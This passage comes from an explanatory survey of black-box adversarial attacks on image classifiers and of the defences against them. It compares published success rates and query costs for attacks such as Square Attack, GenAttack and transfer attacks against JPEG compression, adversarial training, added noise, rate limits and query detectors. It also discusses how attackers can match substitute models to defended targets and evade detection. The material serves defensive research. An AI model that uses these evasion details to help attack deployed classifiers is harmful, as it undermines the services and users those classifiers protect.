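Bit-depth reduction multiplied the median query count by about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, but had little effect on the success rate. The JPEG result makes GenAttack look stronger than it is because Alzantot and colleagues tripled the perturbation budget to 0.15, or about 38 steps on the 0–255 scale, a change that is easy to see.

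ZOO did much worse, succeeding on 8% of ImageNet images against bit-depth reduction and none against JPEG compression. It succeeded on only 18% against the undefended network, so the defences account for only part of its failure. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values, which usually erases ZOO's steps of 0.0001. Alzantot and colleagues say that many attacks that estimate gradients can't be applied directly to such defences. An estimator that uses larger steps should have less trouble, since more of them would cross from one rounded level to the next.

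Randomised reconstruction is harder to attack because the same image gets different scores each time. GenAttack queried every candidate 32 times and averaged the results, which is why the median query count is so high. An adversarial example counted as a success only if the target returned the desired class three times in a row. But the defence lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 80% to 40%. Retraining the network on reconstructed images can reduce this loss.

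In all these tests, GenAttack received the target's outputs after the defence had altered the image, so it could adapt to the alteration. An image made without that feedback is much more fragile. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-152 classifier with a budget of 0.1, then compressed the finished images as JPEGs. The classifier kept nearly all its confidence in the desired class for only 15.33% of Square Attack's images and 2.00% of SimBA's. The median loss of confidence was about 0.5 for each attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Panebianco and colleagues think Square Attack did better because its changes are coarser.

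The contrast matters for transfer attacks because an attacker with no queries can't adjust an image to processing they don't know about. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites a similar finding for label-only attacks. Unknown preprocessing made them seven times less effective, but attacks that took it into account easily overcame it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses examples made on the network being trained. Ensemble adversarial training adds examples made on other networks, which is what a transfer attacker submits. It was the most effective defence against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

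This defence offered much less protection against query-based attacks. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 network trained this way, using the same 100 images and target classes as for the ordinary version. GenAttack's success rate fell from 100% to 95%, and its median query count nearly doubled, to 21,966. If the five failed searches each used the full million queries, counting them adds about 53,000 queries per success.

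That result is from 2018, and adversarial training has improved much since then. Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on nine defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The next table compares an undefended ResNet-50, the same architecture with standard adversarial training, and Swin-L, a large transformer that ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard. LGV is a transfer attack that samples variants of one substitute. TREMBA is a hybrid attack that trains a generator on substitutes and then searches the generator's inputs. All the substitutes had ordinary training.

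| Attack | Type | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Transfer | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Hybrid | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Hybrid | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | Labels only | Under 40% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | Scores | See below | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | White-box | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

The paper reports a 79.04% success rate for Square Attack on the undefended network, but this figure is uncertain because the paper also reports 79% for a test at 16/255. The defended results are clearer. Standard adversarial training reduced LGV's success rate from 90.1% to 2.9%, and Square Attack became the strongest black-box attack by a wide margin.

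On both defended networks, Square Attack succeeded on only about a third as many images as AutoAttack, so it missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. In the MNIST tests, by contrast, random search nearly matched the best white-box attack on the adversarially trained network after up to a million queries. ImageNet photographs have far more values to search, and a practical attacker can't make that many queries.

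The ranking reverses if the attacks are compared by queries per success. If each Square Attack search were limited to 10,000 queries, its 16.1% success rate on ResNet-50 would mean that failed searches use about 52,000 queries for every success. On Swin-L, they would use about 106,000. LGV makes one query per attempt, so it needs about 34 queries per success on ResNet-50 and 97 on Swin-L, though it succeeds on far fewer images.

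A larger perturbation budget helps some attacks much more than others. At 16/255, only Square Attack, SignFlip and TREMBA exceeded a 20% success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues also found that increasing the number of iterations or queries made little difference for most attacks.

Swin-L, the best defence in the test, combines standard adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, extensive pretraining and weight averaging. Three other networks trained with this recipe gave almost the same protection, with Square Attack succeeding on 8.6% to 8.9% of images. The four networks differ in architecture and range from 88 million to 198 million parameters, so the training recipe seems to matter more than architecture or size.

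The network ranked second on the leaderboard did much worse against transfer attacks than its rank suggested. It combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover some accuracy on unaltered images. Several transfer attacks, as well as BASES, succeeded against it more often than against networks with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component shares weaknesses with the attackers' substitute models. A high AutoAttack ranking may therefore overstate a network's resistance to transfer attacks.

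Adversarial training lowers accuracy on the unaltered images that ordinary users submit, though the size of the loss varies. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zou and colleagues, the loss was about four points for the normally trained network. Djilani and colleagues argue that this trade-off no longer applies to very large models with extensive augmentation.

### Matching the substitute to the target

The substitutes in those tests were ordinary networks, but an attacker can also use a publicly available defended model. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the substitute, and added an adversarially trained Swin-B for attacks that use an ensemble. The table shows how the results changed for three attacks.

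| Attack | Target | Ordinary substitutes | Adversarially trained substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | Undefended ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| BASES | Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| TREMBA | Undefended ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 67.5% |
| Ghost Networks | Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES | Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Adversarially trained substitutes lowered the average success rate across all attacks by 35 percentage points on the undefended network and raised it by about 6 points on the defended ones. The 6-point gain is large in relative terms because most attacks had success rates near 1% on the defended networks before.

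Transfer attacks with matched substitutes can again compete with random search. Ghost Networks, using one query to the target, reached nearly the same success rate on Swin-L as Square Attack. BASES did better than Square Attack, but one of its substitutes, Swin-B, is a smaller version of the target from the same developers. The Ghost Networks result is more informative because its substitute was a convolutional network, which differs in design from Swin-L.

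To explain the effect, Djilani and colleagues measured how similar the gradients of substitute and target were on 1,000 images. The gradients of defended targets were more similar to those of defended substitutes than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Adversarial training seems to remove many of the weaknesses that ordinary networks share, so an attack made with an ordinary substitute is aimed at weaknesses the defended target no longer has. A defended substitute directs the attack towards the weaknesses that remain.

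LGV was an exception and improved little or not at all with a defended substitute. It retrains the substitute with a high learning rate before the attack, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that this undoes some of the adversarial training.

The attacker therefore needs some idea of how the target was trained. An attacker who can't query the target has to guess, and a wrong guess in either direction loses most of the success rate. An attacker who can make even a few queries can check which kind of substitute works better.

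### Training settings that pull in opposite directions

A developer's choice of training settings can make one kind of attack harder and the other easier, even without adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They attacked the resulting networks with images transferred from ten substitute models and with Square Attack, which was allowed 500 queries per image. The l-infinity budget was 8/255. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, under the transfer attack, and under Square Attack, in that order.

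| Learning rate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% / 48% / 13% | – |
| 0.001 | 89% / 31% / 20% | 47% / 20% / 12% |
| 0.01 | 93% / 1% / 22% | 65% / 14% / 30% |
| 0.1 | 95% / 0% / 26% | 69% / 11% / 34% |

Training with a lower learning rate makes a classifier more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to Square Attack. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to the smoothness of the loss. A high learning rate tends to produce a network whose loss changes gradually as the image changes, while a low rate tends to produce one whose loss curves more sharply.

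For the query side, they use an earlier bound on the length of the smallest successful perturbation $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3} .$$

Here $c$ is how far the loss must rise for the attack to succeed, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the original image, and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss. Greater curvature lowers the bound, so a smaller perturbation may be enough. A query attack can search for that perturbation directly on the target.

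A transfer attack relies on the substitute's gradient being similar to the target's. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the median cosine similarity between the two gradients was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and close to zero for those trained at the lowest. The targets trained at the lowest rates are less smooth and may have adversarial examples closer to the original image, but the substitute's gradient doesn't point towards them.

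This protection may depend on the attacker using a different training recipe. All ten substitutes used default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. The RobustBlack results suggest that an attacker who trained substitutes at a low rate might recover some of the lost transfer success, though gradients on such uneven loss surfaces may not align with one another either.

The lower learning rates also reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, the network trained at a rate of 0.001 classified only 47% of unaltered images correctly, which probably explains part of its poor result under Square Attack. Few developers would accept that loss to gain nine points against transfer attacks.

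Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other settings for a compromise. The best single CIFAR-10 network had 87% accuracy, with 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under Square Attack. Averaging the outputs of several networks helped more. Three networks trained on separate parts of the data reached 90% accuracy, with 51% under transfer attacks and 47% under Square Attack.

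Adversarial training was still much stronger. The comparison implies that a single adversarially trained network had about 86% accuracy, falling to 69% under transfer attacks and 68% under Square Attack. Its disadvantage is that training takes up to 40 GPU-hours per model. The tuned settings needed 41 passes through the data on average, compared with 186 for the default settings.

### Noise and altered scores

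A service can also interfere with the search, most simply by adding a little random noise to each submitted image before classifying it. The noise usually doesn't change the label for an ordinary user, who sends an image once, but it can hide the differences between the many slightly different images that a query attack compares.

Suppose a new square lowers the margin by 0.01, while noise gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, comparing one answer before the change with one after it gives the right result about 64% of the time. Averaging 16 answers on each side raises that to 92% but takes 16 times as many queries. The random reconstruction in GenAttack's test also increased the number of queries, to 32 for each candidate evaluated.

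Stronger noise also lowers accuracy, because it changes the labels the network gives to ordinary images. Djilani and colleagues describe reducing this loss by fine-tuning the network on noisy images or by adding the noise to features inside the network. Researchers found that adding noise to the features protected the network better than adding it to the image, with minimal loss of accuracy.

Adding noise as a defence is less effective against a transferred image, because the attacker made the image without comparing the target's outputs. The noise can still change the label of an image that lies just past the class boundary. Square Attack's images probably share this weakness, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

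A method called Adversarial Attack on Attackers avoids the loss of accuracy by changing the scores after classification to mislead an attacker's search. Users who only need the label would not notice the change. Its developers also report better calibration, meaning that the scores more closely match the actual chance of being correct.

This defence offers limited protection because an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the label. On the undefended ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05, the best label-only attack needed about ten times as many queries per success as Square Attack. Making the scores misleading, or removing them altogether, therefore can't multiply the queries needed for an untargeted attack there by much more than ten. The limit is higher for targeted attacks. Transfer attacks don't use the scores, so this defence doesn't affect them.

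### Rate limits and query detection

A rate limit caps the number of images an account can submit in a given time, so attacks that need more queries take longer. With a limit of 100 images a day, Square Attack's average of 73 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 fits within one day. ADBA-md, which uses only labels, would need about eight days, and a targeted Square Attack on Inception-v3 would need about 46 days.

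Combining the limit with adversarial training has a much larger effect. Square Attack needs roughly 52,000 queries per success on the defended ResNet-50, which would take well over a year. These times assume one account, and an attacker with several would need proportionally less time.

The same limit would also slow down ordinary customers. Someone labelling 10,000 photographs would need 100 days to finish. A service can set higher limits for verified customers, but a limit low enough to stop an efficient attack will interfere with many legitimate uses.

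With query detection, the service keeps a record of recent images and flags any account that submits many near-copies of one picture. Square Attack submits such near-copies. After 1,000 iterations, each new image differs from the best one so far only in a square covering about 0.3% of its area. The service can then block the account before the search finishes.

The record takes up storage and holds information about customers' images, which they may not want kept. A strict detector would also block legitimate users who submit near-copies, such as consecutive video frames or several edits of the same photograph. Panebianco and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have weakened some of these detectors, although a sudden increase in queries may still attract attention.

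Detection of this kind can't identify a single transferred image. The attacker makes all the intermediate versions on the substitute, so the service receives only the final image and has no earlier near-copy to compare it with. Hybrid attacks that succeed within two or three queries leave almost as little to detect.

A service can still examine the image itself. Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier to separate original images from adversarial ones by the strength of their spatial frequencies. It detected 91% of Square Attack's images, and 99% of the images it flagged were adversarial. They attribute this detection rate to the stripes Square Attack adds at the start, which create strong high-frequency patterns. The same method detected only 26% of SimBA's images.

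These figures come from 150 adversarial images per attack, with a separate classifier trained for each. They show that Square Attack leaves a recognisable trace, but not that one detector can catch every attack. The test didn't include transferred images. False alarms would also matter more in practice, where adversarial images are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary images would raise 1,000 false alarms a day at a service receiving a million such images daily.
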